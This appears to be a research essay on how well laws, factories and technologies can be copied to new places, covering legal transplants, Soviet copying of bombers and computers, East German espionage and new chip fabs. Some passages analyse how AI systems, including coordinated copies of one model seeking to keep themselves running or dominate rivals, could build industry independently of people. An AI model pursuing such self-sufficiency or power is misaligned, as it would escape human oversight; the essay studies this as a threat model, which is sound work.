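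The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The calculation also controls for membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Only four of the 28 unreceptive transplants were members, compared with 18 of the other 21 countries, so the data can barely separate the effect of a bad transplant from other differences between OECD members and non-members. Settler colonies also received people, money and skills along with their law, so familiarity with the law may explain only part of their advantage.

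### A courthouse with almost no cases

An organisation can copy more than a text and still not work. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for organisations that adopt the outward form of successful ones elsewhere, which hides that they don't do the same job. In the Solomon Islands, which were recovering from violence in the early 2000s, an international mission provided a modern, multimillion-dollar courthouse and jail. Officials used the courthouse twice in its first year. A backlog of 800 cases kept growing, magistrates seldom visited, and the government paid its staff only when it had the money.

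Pritchett and colleagues argue that mimicry persists because an organisation can win support by pointing to recognised best practice instead of getting results, and donors often reward this. Mozambique adopted model budget laws and an advanced computer system for public spending. Assessors gave the country an average grade of B for its rules on paper and C for how officials applied them. Officials complained that nobody had asked what kind of system they needed.

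Progress through imported reform has been slow. On a scale that gives Somalia 1 and Singapore 10, Myanmar's government scored 2.5 for effectiveness in 2008, sixty years after independence. Even if it started at 1, it had gained only 0.025 points a year, and at that pace it would need another 300 years to reach 10. For the 15 weakest states, the projected wait averages 672 years across three such measures. These figures are a poor forecast, since Singapore became independent only in 1965, but they suggest that decades of imported reform achieved little in many places.

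Pritchett and colleagues make an exception for problems with the same technical solution everywhere, such as vaccination and stopping hyperinflation. They think copying fails mainly in work like teaching and judging, where thousands of people must use discretion every day.

### Japan and the Rhineland

Meiji Japan, the most famous success, copied Western law selectively. The government that took power in 1868 reorganised the courts in the 1870s, and judges introduced pieces of Western law case by case before the country had full codes. Early drafts of the civil code followed French law. The final version relied mainly on German law but left room for local custom. John Henry Wigmore, an American legal scholar who watched the reforms, concluded that the new codes did not conflict with existing custom.

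Japan's leaders badly wanted the reforms to work. Western governments would not let Japanese courts try Western citizens until Japan had a legal system they recognised. The leaders could build on a state that already had educated officials and collected taxes. They were also ready to use force, as when they crushed a samurai rebellion in 1877.

Parts of Germany had much less choice, because French armies occupied territories in the west and north-west after 1792. They introduced equality before the law, ended what remained of feudal landholding, and abolished the guilds, which had restricted entry to trades. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment because the French had chosen the territories for defence and ideology, not for their economic prospects. They compared 19 territories, some of which France never ruled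 and others of which it ruled for up to 19 years. They lacked income data, so they measured prosperity by the share of people living in towns of more than 5,000.

Acemoglu and colleagues compared each territory with its own past and tested whether towns grew faster where French rule had lasted longer. In their main sample, the 13 territories west of the river Elbe, they found no effect by 1850. By 1900, when the average urban share of the population was about 40%, each year of French rule was associated with an extra 0.63 percentage points, or about 12 points for 19 years. But the standard error is 0.41, so the 0.63 estimate is not statistically significant by itself. They are more confident that the reforms did no lasting harm than that they did good.

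Kopsidis and Bromley (2015), in *The French revolution and German industrialization*, object that many of the reform dates are wrong. The original study gave each territory an index, the average number of years that four reforms had been in force. Kopsidis and Bromley dropped the abolition of serfdom, which had largely disappeared before the French came, and corrected 31 of the other 57 dates. Most of the contrast between the groups then vanished:

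| Territories | Index in 1850, original dates | Index in 1850, corrected dates |
|---|---|---|
| Under French rule | 32.4 | 32.8 |
| Not occupied, west of the Elbe | 16.3 | 28.5 |
| Not occupied, east of the Elbe | 25.1 | 32.0 |

They also doubt that occupation could change an economy half a century later when it lasted only three to six years, as it did in most of the occupied territories. They say 5% of Germans lived under French rule for longer than that, but the population figures in their own table give about 14%. They think coal better explains the growth of towns. Acemoglu and colleagues had found similar results after excluding the Ruhr coalfield, but the Rhineland had coal too.

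County-level data also count against an economic benefit. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work*, re-examined 447 Prussian counties and found that French rule had no visible effect on later prosperity after he allowed for older regional differences. The west was ahead before the French arrived. Around 1800, 14 of the 16 industrial regions in Prussian territory were in the Rhineland or Westphalia. Acemoglu and colleagues had also allowed for how far east each territory lay, and their estimate of the effect of French rule rose. But their 13 territories are too few to separate the effect of French rule from that of a western location, so Edwards's result deserves more weight. Edwards also rejects an earlier finding from the same counties that the reforms succeeded where the population was culturally closer to the French.

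Foreign law clearly took root in the Rhineland, whether or not it made the region richer. When Prussia took over most of the region in 1815, a new local elite that had risen under the French successfully fought to keep the French civil and commercial codes. In Hanover, Brunswick and Hesse-Kassel, the old rulers came back and reversed most of the reforms.

The Japanese carefully adapted foreign law, while the French mostly imposed their own, so adaptation seems helpful but not essential. In both cases a group with real power wanted the new rules, and someone had used force against those who stood to lose from them. Acemoglu distinguishes the formal power a constitution gives from the actual power that comes from money, organisation and the ability to threaten violence. A reformer who changes only the formal rules leaves the old elite with the means to ignore them or change them back.

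### Who stands in the way of clean water?

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama applies a similar argument to AI in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an essay published by the online magazine Persuasion on 8 October 2025. He heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that artificial general intelligence would soon bring clean drinking water to struggling cities in poor countries. He replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like.

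The obstacles Fukuyama lists come from other people. Residents don't want to pay more for water. Unionised workers at the water authority fear that automation will cost them their jobs, and businesses don't want anyone digging up their streets. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. In many cities, armed gangs buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices, and will attack anyone who threatens the trade. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles, but "it will have no way of overcoming them".

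He is right that engineering knowledge does not remove these people, but he doesn't argue for the last claim, and human reformers have sometimes overcome them. In 1993 the water authority in Phnom Penh, Cambodia's capital, lost about 70% of its water to leaks and theft. Its new director, Ek Sonn Chan, put in meters, disciplined staff, raised prices and cut off powerful customers who would not pay. About 15 years later, losses had fallen to roughly 6%. Pritchett and colleagues estimate that the Cambodian state as a whole would need 159 years at its past pace to reach Singapore's level, so one agency can improve far faster than the government around it. But Ek Sonn Chan had the prime minister's backing and foreign money for the pipes.

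### A better negotiator and administrator

An AI system might do such work more often and more reliably than exceptional officials can. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, accepts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI plans for economic development must account for corruption and weak institutions. He is less confident about growth in poor countries than about new inventions. But he points out that countries have escaped poverty and people have eradicated diseases, and he thinks the decisions involved have "high returns to intelligence".

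Some of the obstacles to clean water look open to bargaining, but a deal may fail if the people who stand to lose don't trust the city to keep paying them. Suppose a new system would be worth $10 million a year to residents and would cost water sellers, utility workers and shopkeepers $4 million. The city could pay the losers $5 million a year and everyone would gain. A tireless negotiator that had talked to every household could find and explain such a deal. But the losers may expect the payments to stop once the pipes are laid. If they see only a 30% chance that the city will keep its word, the promise of $5 million is worth $1.5 million to them, which is less than they would lose, so they will keep resisting.

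Governments make such promises believable by accepting limits on their own power. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that parliamentary rule after 1688 helped England's economy because it committed the government to repaying its loans. An AI system that controlled the payments could provide a similar guarantee, but only if the city could not easily replace the system.

AI has a clearer advantage in administration. Researchers who visited rural Indian schools in 1996 found 48% of teachers absent. They returned in 2008, after a large national programme of building, hiring and training, and preliminary results showed the same rate. An AI tutor would at least be available. An AI auditor could check every payment that Mozambique's ministries make, easing the shortage of people who do routine work honestly.

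Somebody must still act on what the auditor finds. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development* (2026) argues that AI tools can help states that already work fairly well, but that these tools need strong institutions and do not create them. Software that detects tax evasion is useless if the government will not collect from powerful families, and buying it may become another form of mimicry. Rethink Priorities also warns that AI makes surveillance cheaper, which would help rulers who would rather suppress complaints than supply water. An AI adviser might therefore strengthen a repressive government more easily than it could build independent courts.

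An AI system might also gain authority without building anything, because people give it that authority. Fukuyama himself predicts in *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation* that people will delegate too much authority to machines. A system that ran a country's tax office would have officials, courts and police to enforce its decisions from the first day, as long as they kept obeying it.

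### Copies that trust each other

A group of AI systems might not need most of these institutions among themselves. Contracts, audits and courts let people deal with strangers whose interests differ from their own. If a thousand copies of one model had the same goals and knew it, a copy that ran a mine could send ore to a copy that ran a smelter without an invoice or fear of fraud. They would save the cost of lawyers and the decades that human societies have needed to build trust in their courts.

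Copies with the same goals would still have to coordinate their work. Two copies might order the same truck, or each might assume that another was inspecting a boiler, so they would need records, schedules and a way to settle disagreements about facts. They would also need to detect any copy that an outsider had altered. Copies whose owners gave them different instructions might not even share the same goals. But engineers can write much of what this coordination requires as software and install it in every copy at once, which no government can do with its citizens.

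The group loses this advantage when it deals with people. To run a mine, it needs a title to the land that other people respect, and it has to buy explosives and spare parts from firms that expect payment. Those firms will want someone they can sue, so an AI system would probably need a human or a company to sign for it. If local courts don't work, the copies will have to pay in advance or deal only with firms they know, as the cloth mill did. They could reduce this dependence by making more of their own supplies, but even a mine that bought and sold nothing would need the government of the country it was in to leave it alone.

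## What did the Soviet Union gain by copying and stealing technology?

The Soviet government owned the land, ran the suppliers and could order them to cooperate, so it could open a mine without anyone's permission. It also had able scientists, money for its highest priorities, and many foreign designs that it had bought or stolen. Its record is probably the closest historical test of whether designs and capable people are enough to reproduce an industry. The test is imperfect because central planning wasted effort in ways that an AI system might avoid.

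### Whole factories, with teachers

During the first five-year plan, which began in 1928, the Soviet government bought entire plants from abroad. Albert Kahn's architecture firm in Detroit designed about 500 Soviet factories between 1929 and 1932 and trained about 4,000 engineers and draughtsmen. The government paid partly with grain, which it kept exporting while millions of people starved.

In May 1929 the Ford Motor Company agreed to provide drawings, patents and advice for a car and truck plant at Nizhny Novgorod, a city soon renamed Gorky, and to train Soviet workers in its own factories. The plant built its first trucks in January 1932. The planners had wanted 100,000 vehicles a year, but the plant took until April 1935 to make its first 100,000. By then Ford had moved on to newer models, but that hardly mattered to a country short of trucks, and the plant kept building versions of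 the old Ford truck through the Second World War.

Soviet planners modeled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, on the United States Steel plant at Gary, Indiana, and in 1930 hired an engineering firm from Cleveland. The works made its first iron early in 1932 and its first steel in 1933. Managers had started the first furnace in midwinter against the Americans' advice, and soon had to shut it down for repairs.

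These purchases included designs, machines, and experts to answer questions, and lacked only an experienced workforce. Building the plants took two or three years, and learning to run them well took several more.

### A bomber in two years

In the second half of 1944, four American B-29 bombers came down in the Soviet Far East, and three of them could fly again. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world and had cost the United States more to develop than the atomic bomb. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy it within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) describes how Tupolev's staff took one aircraft apart, then measured, weighed, photographed and analysed every piece. They kept a second for reference and flew the third. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. More than 270 were in service by 1950, and CBS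 News' *'Piece By Piece'* puts the final total at 850.

Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet in American thicknesses, so engineers had to work out for each part whether it could be slightly heavier or whether a thinner metric sheet would be strong enough. They still kept the aircraft within 1% of its intended weight. The remote-controlled guns needed switches and other parts that no Soviet factory had made before. Tupolev could call on scores of design bureaus, dozens of research institutes and hundreds of factories, whose staff worked 12 to 14 hours a day, seven days a week. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, enforced the deadline.

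The copiers had two advantages over someone working only from blueprints. They had working examples, so they could measure details that no drawing recorded. They also did not have to copy the engine, often the hardest part of an aircraft. Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence for years, and the Soviets had developed an engine from them that was good enough to use instead.

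The Soviet Union wanted an aircraft that could carry an atomic bomb, and the Tu-4, its copy of the B-29, did that in 1951. The work also left Soviet suppliers able to make plastics and electronics that they could not make in 1945. But the B-29 was about to go out of date when it was copied. The B-47, the first American jet bomber to go into mass production, first flew seven months after the Tu-4, and within a few years Soviet-built jets were shooting down B-29s over Korea.

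### An industry for one bomb

Soviet physicists had a spy's plans of the American plutonium bomb, but they did not test their copy until August 1949. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved one or two years. Most of the remaining time went on things that no spy could send. The country had little uranium in 1945. Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, later said that the uranium Soviet teams found in occupied Germany had saved about a year, which matches the lower estimate for all the espionage. Several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners, worked on the mines, plants and closed cities.

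In 1951 the same physicists tested a better bomb of their own design. They had copied the American one first because they knew it worked, and they could have been killed if they failed. The stolen design therefore mainly reduced the risk of a failed test.

### Machines without their workers

After the war the Soviet Union also dismantled factories in its zone of Germany to take them home. Estimates vary, but it dismantled at least 2,000 plants, which held perhaps a third of the zone's industrial capacity. The teams worked in a hurry, often with unskilled labour, and rival ministries competed for the same equipment. Many machines rusted in railway sidings or arrived without the drawings, tools and people needed to set them up. In 1946 the government changed course and took about 200 of the larger remaining factories into Soviet ownership but left them in Germany, where their own workers ran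 them and shipped the output east.

The optical firm Carl Zeiss of Jena shows how much the people mattered. In June 1945, before handing the city to the Soviets, the American army took about 80 of the firm's managers and scientists west. They started again in Oberkochen with hardly any machines, and their company became one of the world's leading makers of optical instruments. Soviet teams then removed most of the Jena works and some of its specialists. German staff trained workers at the Arsenal factory in Kyiv, which was making Zeiss's Contax camera under a new name by about 1948 and produced versions of it with few changes until the 1980s. The workers who had stayed in Jena also rebuilt their plant. The group that went west with hardly any machines did at least as well as the Soviets did with most of the plant and some of its specialists. However, Zeiss's customers, its reputation and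 West Germany's recovery also helped the Oberkochen firm, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of skill.

In October 1946 Soviet officers moved more than 2,000 German specialists and their families to the Soviet Union in a single operation. How much the specialists contributed depended on how the Soviets used them. Engineers from Junkers and BMW worked with Soviet colleagues in Kuibyshev on the turboprop engine that still powers the Tu-95 bomber. The rocket engineers helped reproduce the German V-2, which flew as a Soviet-built missile in 1948. After that, the Soviets kept most of the rocket engineers on an island in a lake and asked them questions, but built none of their new designs. They sent them home in the 1950s, by which time Soviet engineers could continue without them.

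### Copying computers that would not stand still

At the end of 1967 the Soviet government ordered a family of compatible computers, and its planners chose to copy IBM's System/360, which American customers had been using since 1965. Copying was attractive because the machines would run the huge stock of programs already written for IBM. Sergei Lebedev, who had just designed the country's best scientific computer, opposed the plan. By the time the first models appeared in 1972, IBM had started to deliver its next generation, System/370. Soviet equivalents of System/370 followed only in the late 1970s.

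The Soviet Union also copied Intel's microprocessors. Intel released the 8080 in 1974, and a Soviet copy was in use by 1979. Soviet engineers finished their copy of the 8086, a 1978 design, around 1985.

A delay of that length matters far more in industries where technology improves quickly. If a technology improves by 2% a year, a copier seven years behind has a product about 13% worse than the best. The number of transistors on a leading chip was doubling roughly every two years, so a seven-year delay left the copier with about one-eleventh as many (2^3.5 ≈ 11). Each generation of chips also needed purer materials and new production equipment. Western firms bought these from specialised suppliers in several countries, but a Western embargo kept Soviet buyers from getting most of them. Soviet ministries therefore had to copy the suppliers' products as well, and then copy the newer products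 that replaced them.

### What the Stasi's records show

Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, estimated how much an average piece of stolen information was worth to East Germany, which case histories can't show. They used a database from the Stasi, the East German secret police, that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. An earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017), describes its records, which cover 189,725 items from 2,968 informants. Each item has a date, a source and keywords such as "Microelectronics" or "IBM".

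Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to assign items to 16 industrial sectors. They then tested whether sectors that had received more information for their size caught up faster with West Germany over the next three years. Their measure was again the residual, total factor productivity (A):

change in log(A_West / A_East) = β × (items received / East German output) + controls

The controls included the initial gap, patent applications in both countries, and fixed differences between sectors and between years. A negative β means information narrowed the gap. In the 2017 version, β was −0.049 (standard error 0.013).

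The Stasi might have sent its spies to sectors where it expected progress anyway. To check, Glitz and Meyersson looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, for instance because they retired or lost their jobs. The estimated effect more than doubled. They also repeated the test on 18 other countries, which never received the stolen material, and found no comparable effect.

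In the published version they conclude that without the espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower in 1989. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) gives the same result as a gain of about 15%. That was an excellent return on a small budget, but it closed little of the gap with West Germany. In the 2017 data, East German productivity was about 35% of the West German level, and a 13.3% reduction would have put it at about 30%.

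Stolen information helped most where East German firms were already close to the West. Its estimated effect in the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps was about 12 times that in the quarter with the largest gaps, where it was indistinguishable from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think firms near the frontier were better able to use what they received. Most of the gain seems to have come from a few items the Stasi rated "very valuable". But some items rated low-value also appeared to help, so the ratings were not a reliable guide.

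About two-thirds of the usable items concerned electronics and computers, but West German productivity in that sector still rose from about 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that it would have been 6.6 times without espionage. Carl Zeiss Jena, which had formally asked the Stasi for samples of a one-megabit memory chip, presented the first few of its own in 1988, about two years after Japanese firms began mass-producing such chips.

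Stealing also seems to have displaced research. Sectors that received more information later filed fewer patent applications, while West German patenting did not change. The drop in patenting may overstate the loss of research, because a firm can hardly patent a stolen design. In the 2017 simulations, the extra research that East German firms would have done without espionage makes up for only about a quarter of the productivity they would have lost. The historian Kristie Macrakis nevertheless judges the programme a failure in the end, because secrecy hindered the open exchange that good research needs. Meyersson comes close to agreeing about the long run. In a *Science* report quoted by OODA Loop, he calls espionage "a way to keep up" and not a route to world leadership.

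### Have weapons become too complex to steal?

The political scientists Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue that copying has become much harder since Stalin's time. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), they compare imperial Germany's naval race with Britain and China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. Germany put its first modern battleship into service about three years after Britain's *Dreadnought*. China had better access to foreign technology than Germany did, through trade, investment and hacking, but still lagged behind the United States after decades of work.

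They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has hundreds of thousands of components, and a slight impurity in a turbine blade or a badly tightened fastener can ruin it. Thousands of people each hold part of the knowledge needed to avoid such faults. In an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way to Military Technological Superiority*, they say that stolen designs may be incomplete, out of date or impossible to follow without the right production methods. Their best example was jet engines. China had worked on modern fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in ten years, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests. By contrast, the Soviet Union bought British Rolls-Royce jet engines in 1946 and had copies in mass-produced fighters by about 1949.

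Robert Farley, a scholar of military affairs, objected that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. The Gillis replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that second place may be worth little when a small flaw lets radar find the aircraft. Their reply is reasonable for a contest between two air forces, but with it they concede that China had overtaken every other country that tried. Other critics argued that a determined government will find a way, and the Gillis answered that determination cannot replace years of practice.

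The Gillis' evidence on engines is now partly out of date. China displayed a J-20 stealth fighter with Chinese engines in 2021, according to Li (2026) in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth fighters*. Lenta.ru (2026) reports that the J-15 naval fighter, whose weak engines the Gillis had singled out, now has a version with Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. Two Chinese designs for a more advanced generation began flight tests in December 2024, and Air Data News says the Pentagon expects such aircraft to be in service by 2035.

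Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, notes that the J-20As rehearsing for an air show on 4 December still had the older WS-10 engine, and that nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have its successor, the WS-15. Reports put the strongest WS-10s at 32,000 to 35,000 pounds of thrust, at best about the same as the engine of the American F-22, which entered service in 2005. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from a Franco-American company. So the Gillis were right that China would need a long time, though it would be a mistake to read them as saying that it would stop making progress.

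China has moved faster where foreign firms taught it openly. In 2004 it began buying high-speed trains from Japanese and European makers on condition that they share the technology, and by 2017 it was running trains of its own design. It also leads the world in making batteries and electric cars, though it still lags in the most advanced chips. The 2014 USCC testimony *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* attributes the improvement in Chinese weapons to better manufacturing combined with foreign technology, some of it stolen. This fits the East German finding that secrets help firms most when they can almost do without them.

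Technology theft can hurt the victim more than it helps the thief. Kao and Tadepalli (*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, 2026) studied 164 known incidents of economic espionage at American firms, and China was the beneficiary in 80% of them. The firms' revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years, but did not fall where the theft had failed. They found no sign that China gained a larger share of world exports as a result, though the evidence on exports is less certain than the evidence on firms.

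### A fixed target and a moving one

The Soviet copies took less time than their reputation suggests, once one counts from the order to start work:

| Original | Order or contract | First copy | Time taken | The original by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford truck | May 1929 | January 1932 | 2 years 8 months | Ford was replacing it |
| B-29 bomber | June 1945 | May 1947 | 1 year 11 months | Still in front-line use |
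| Atomic bomb | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years | Improved, but the first design still worked |
| IBM System/360 | December 1967 | 1972 | 4 to 5 years | IBM was selling its successor |

The Soviet Union took only slightly longer to copy the computer than the bomb. Old bombs and trucks remained useful, but a computer lost much of its value as soon as a better one went on sale. The Soviet Union did well when it could choose a design, hold it fixed and put a large industrial base behind it, but did badly with technologies whose designs and suppliers kept changing.

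An AI system that copied faster would fall less far behind. If transistor counts double every two years, a copier one year behind has about 70% as many transistors on its chips as the best chip has, compared with 9% for a copier seven years behind. If the system only wanted to keep itself running, it might not need the best chip, and could then copy most of industry at a fixed level of technology. To dominate rivals who were still improving, it would have to catch up with technology that kept advancing.

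Tupolev could copy a bomber in two years because hundreds of factories already existed, and one of them already made a suitable engine. Faster thinking would not have removed the need for these factories. Fifteen years earlier, when the Soviet Union lacked such factories, it bought them from people who already knew how to build them.

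## How hard is it to reproduce a leading-edge chip factory elsewhere?

The Soviet Union copied chips less successfully than most products, because the designs kept changing and each generation needed new machines from specialised foreign suppliers. Both obstacles are larger today. Only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States have long experience of running leading-edge fabs, the factories that make the most advanced chips in commercial production. Three recent attempts to make such chips somewhere new started with different resources. TSMC took its own process to Arizona, the Japanese start-up Rapidus licensed one from IBM, and China's SMIC lacked the best machines.

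### Three months on a wafer

A chip starts as a small part of a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across. One machine lays a thin film on the wafer, and another coats the film with photoresist, a liquid that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects a pattern onto the photoresist. Other machines etch the pattern into the film, add atoms that change how the silicon conducts, and polish the surface flat for the next layer. A leading-edge chip has dozens of layers. Making it takes more than a thousand steps and about three months, and a speck of dust too small to see can ruin it.

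Yield is the share of chips that work. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, a chip of area A escapes them all with probability:

Y = e^(−AD)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, 90% of phone chips with an area of 1 square centimetre are free of defects, compared with 45% of AI chips with an area of 8 square centimetres. At 0.5 defects, the figures are 61% and 2%. Manufacturers can sell more of the large chips than this, because they can switch off faulty sections. But a fab with the right design and the right machines can still make usable phone chips and hardly any usable AI chips.

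### Light from molten tin

The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print is about k₁λ/NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ depends on the process and is about 0.28 at best. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and have an NA of 1.35, so they can print lines about 40 nm wide. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm, and most have an NA of 0.33, so they can print lines about 11 nm wide.

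Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. They cost around $250 million each, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). In each machine, lasers hit molten tin 50,000 times a second and turn it into a plasma that emits EUV light. Glass would absorb this light, so the machine focuses it with mirrors that take the German firm Zeiss months to make. Zeiss makes its lithography optics in Oberkochen, where the staff the Americans took out of Jena in 1945 started again. ASML buys from about 5,000 suppliers. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but manufacturers did not sell chips made with the machines until 2019.

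### Down to the bends in the pipes

Even with the same machines, a new fab used to have lower yields than the one it copied. Intel responded with a policy called Copy Exactly. Its engineers perfect a process in one fab, then copy to the other fabs everything that might affect the result. They use the same machine models, settings and chemicals, and even match the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They compare measurements at every stage, from the gas entering a machine to the finished chip. An engineer at one fab may not introduce an improvement alone.

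Intel matches new fabs to existing ones because its engineers cannot tell in advance which of thousands of details matter. The same practice would have protected the makers of Fogbank, whose cleaner process removed an impurity that the product needed. But it requires a working fab to compare with and suppliers willing to sell the same machines. TSMC, which also follows this practice, had both when it expanded to Arizona.

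### TSMC in Arizona

In May 2020 TSMC announced a $12 billion fab in Phoenix, with production to start in 2024. In 2023 it postponed the start to 2025, saying it could not find enough workers skilled in installing the machines. The fab began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement. In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American business said the fab's trial yields were about four percentage points higher than those of comparable fabs in Taiwan.

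何 (2026), in *台積電亞利桑那廠營運規模擴大 第二季營收突破400億元*, reports that TSMC's Arizona operation first made a profit in early 2025 and that its revenue passed 40 billion Taiwan dollars in the second quarter of 2026, about 3% of TSMC's total. The site now supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026).

The Arizona fab still lacks some of what TSMC has in Taiwan. 何 also notes that some of its AI chips go back to Taiwan for packaging, the step that connects chips to one another and to their memory. The fab makes chips of the 4 nm generation (a label, not a measurement), while TSMC's Taiwanese fabs have been producing 2 nm chips since late 2025. According to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), the planned cost of the whole site is $265 billion, and 3 nm production at the second fab is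 expected in the second half of 2027.

TSMC appears to be getting faster at bringing its Arizona fabs into production. It held a ceremony for the first fab's first machines in December 2022, about two years before volume production. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that machines were due to start arriving at the second fab in the last quarter of 2026, so the plan allows roughly a year before volume production. TSMC has yet to meet that schedule.

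### Rapidus and a licence from IBM

Eight Japanese companies founded Rapidus in August 2022, when the most advanced processors made in Japan were from the 40 nm generation. Rapidus wants to go straight to 2 nm. It has plenty of money, since the Japanese state has provided 2.6 trillion yen (roughly $17 billion), according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). It can also buy EUV machines.

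Rapidus bought the process from IBM, which, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *2027-ben indul a japán 2 nanométeres chipgyártás* (2026), does not manufacture chips itself. IBM has made 2 nm chips in a research laboratory, and Rapidus sent engineers there, who could learn how to make a good chip but not how to make millions of them cheaply. They were a little like the British physicists who learned about the TEA laser from someone who had never built one.

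Rapidus started its pilot line in April 2025 (EconoTimes, *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production*, 2026). By July 2026 it had an EUV machine running and a 2 nm prototype but no committed customer for large volumes, according to *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026). The most worrying news came in November, when *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company's transistors work but that it has difficulty combining them into memory cells. SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, is a demanding test because a chip may have hundreds of millions of cells, each usually made of six tightly packed transistors that must match closely.

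Rapidus plans to begin selling standard chips for products such as cars and robots between October 2027 and March 2028. Its high-performance chips for AI data centres have slipped to fiscal 2028 or later, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028*. An executive blamed the delay on growing demands from customers, which have slowed work on the files that chip designers need to use the process.

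If Rapidus meets its target date, it will have gone from nothing to commercial chips in a little over five years, less than a year longer than TSMC took in Arizona and with a newer process. That would be strong evidence that money, machines and a licence can replace most of a manufacturer's experience. The trouble with memory cells makes the date doubtful, but inexperience may not be the cause, since Intel had decades of practice and still got its 10 nm process into volume production about three years late.

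### SMIC without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had state support and experienced people. Liang Mong-song, its co-chief executive, had led research at TSMC and then worked for Samsung. SMIC ordered an EUV lithography machine from the Dutch company ASML in 2018, but the United States pressed the Dutch government to stop the sale. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold one to a customer in China.

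SMIC therefore makes its advanced chips with DUV machines, mostly from ASML. These can print 40 nm lines with 40 nm gaps, a pattern that repeats every 80 nm. To get a finer pattern, engineers coat both sides of each printed line and then remove the line, which leaves two thinner ones. Repeating this gives four. The research firm SemiAnalysis took apart the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip that SMIC made this way. Its tightest wiring repeats every 32.5 nm, according to a summary of the findings, 虎嗅网's *SemiAnalysis公开麒麟9030拆解报告* (2026). Doubling the lines only reduces the repeat distance to 40 nm, so SMIC had to quadruple them.

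The Kirin 9030, a chip made by SMIC that went on sale in late 2025, has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N6 process, which entered production in 2020, has 107.7 million, so on this measure SMIC was about five years behind TSMC. The chip's transistor density was also 38% lower than that of Intel's newest process, 18A, according to James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*.

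The result is less impressive than its density suggests. The extra steps raise costs and create more opportunities for defects, and the teardown found that the walls of the finest wiring trenches sloped. 三立新聞網's *華為新晶片殘酷真相曝！中芯靠蠻力追趕台積電 效能慘輸3年* reports SemiAnalysis's judgement that yields are low but gives no figure. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's AI chips, which SMIC made with an earlier process, had a yield of about 40%, up from 20% a year before. That is poor, but doubling the yield in one year suggests that SMIC was learning quickly. SMIC has since licensed its two latest processes to another Chinese manufacturer, Hua Hong, which can now learn from SMIC's experience.

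SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 91% of it from China, according to *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (Ma, 2026). Much of that revenue comes from older and simpler chips, so it does not prove that the most advanced ones cover their costs.

### China's own lithography machines

Chinese firms are also trying to replace ASML. In July 2026 a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, began producing immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). ASML makes about 130 a year (James 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*). The Straits Times' unnamed source said the Chinese machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's.

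The news surprised forecasters. *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) points out that a month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines are not commercial scale, so the forecast could still be right, but it now looks too slow.

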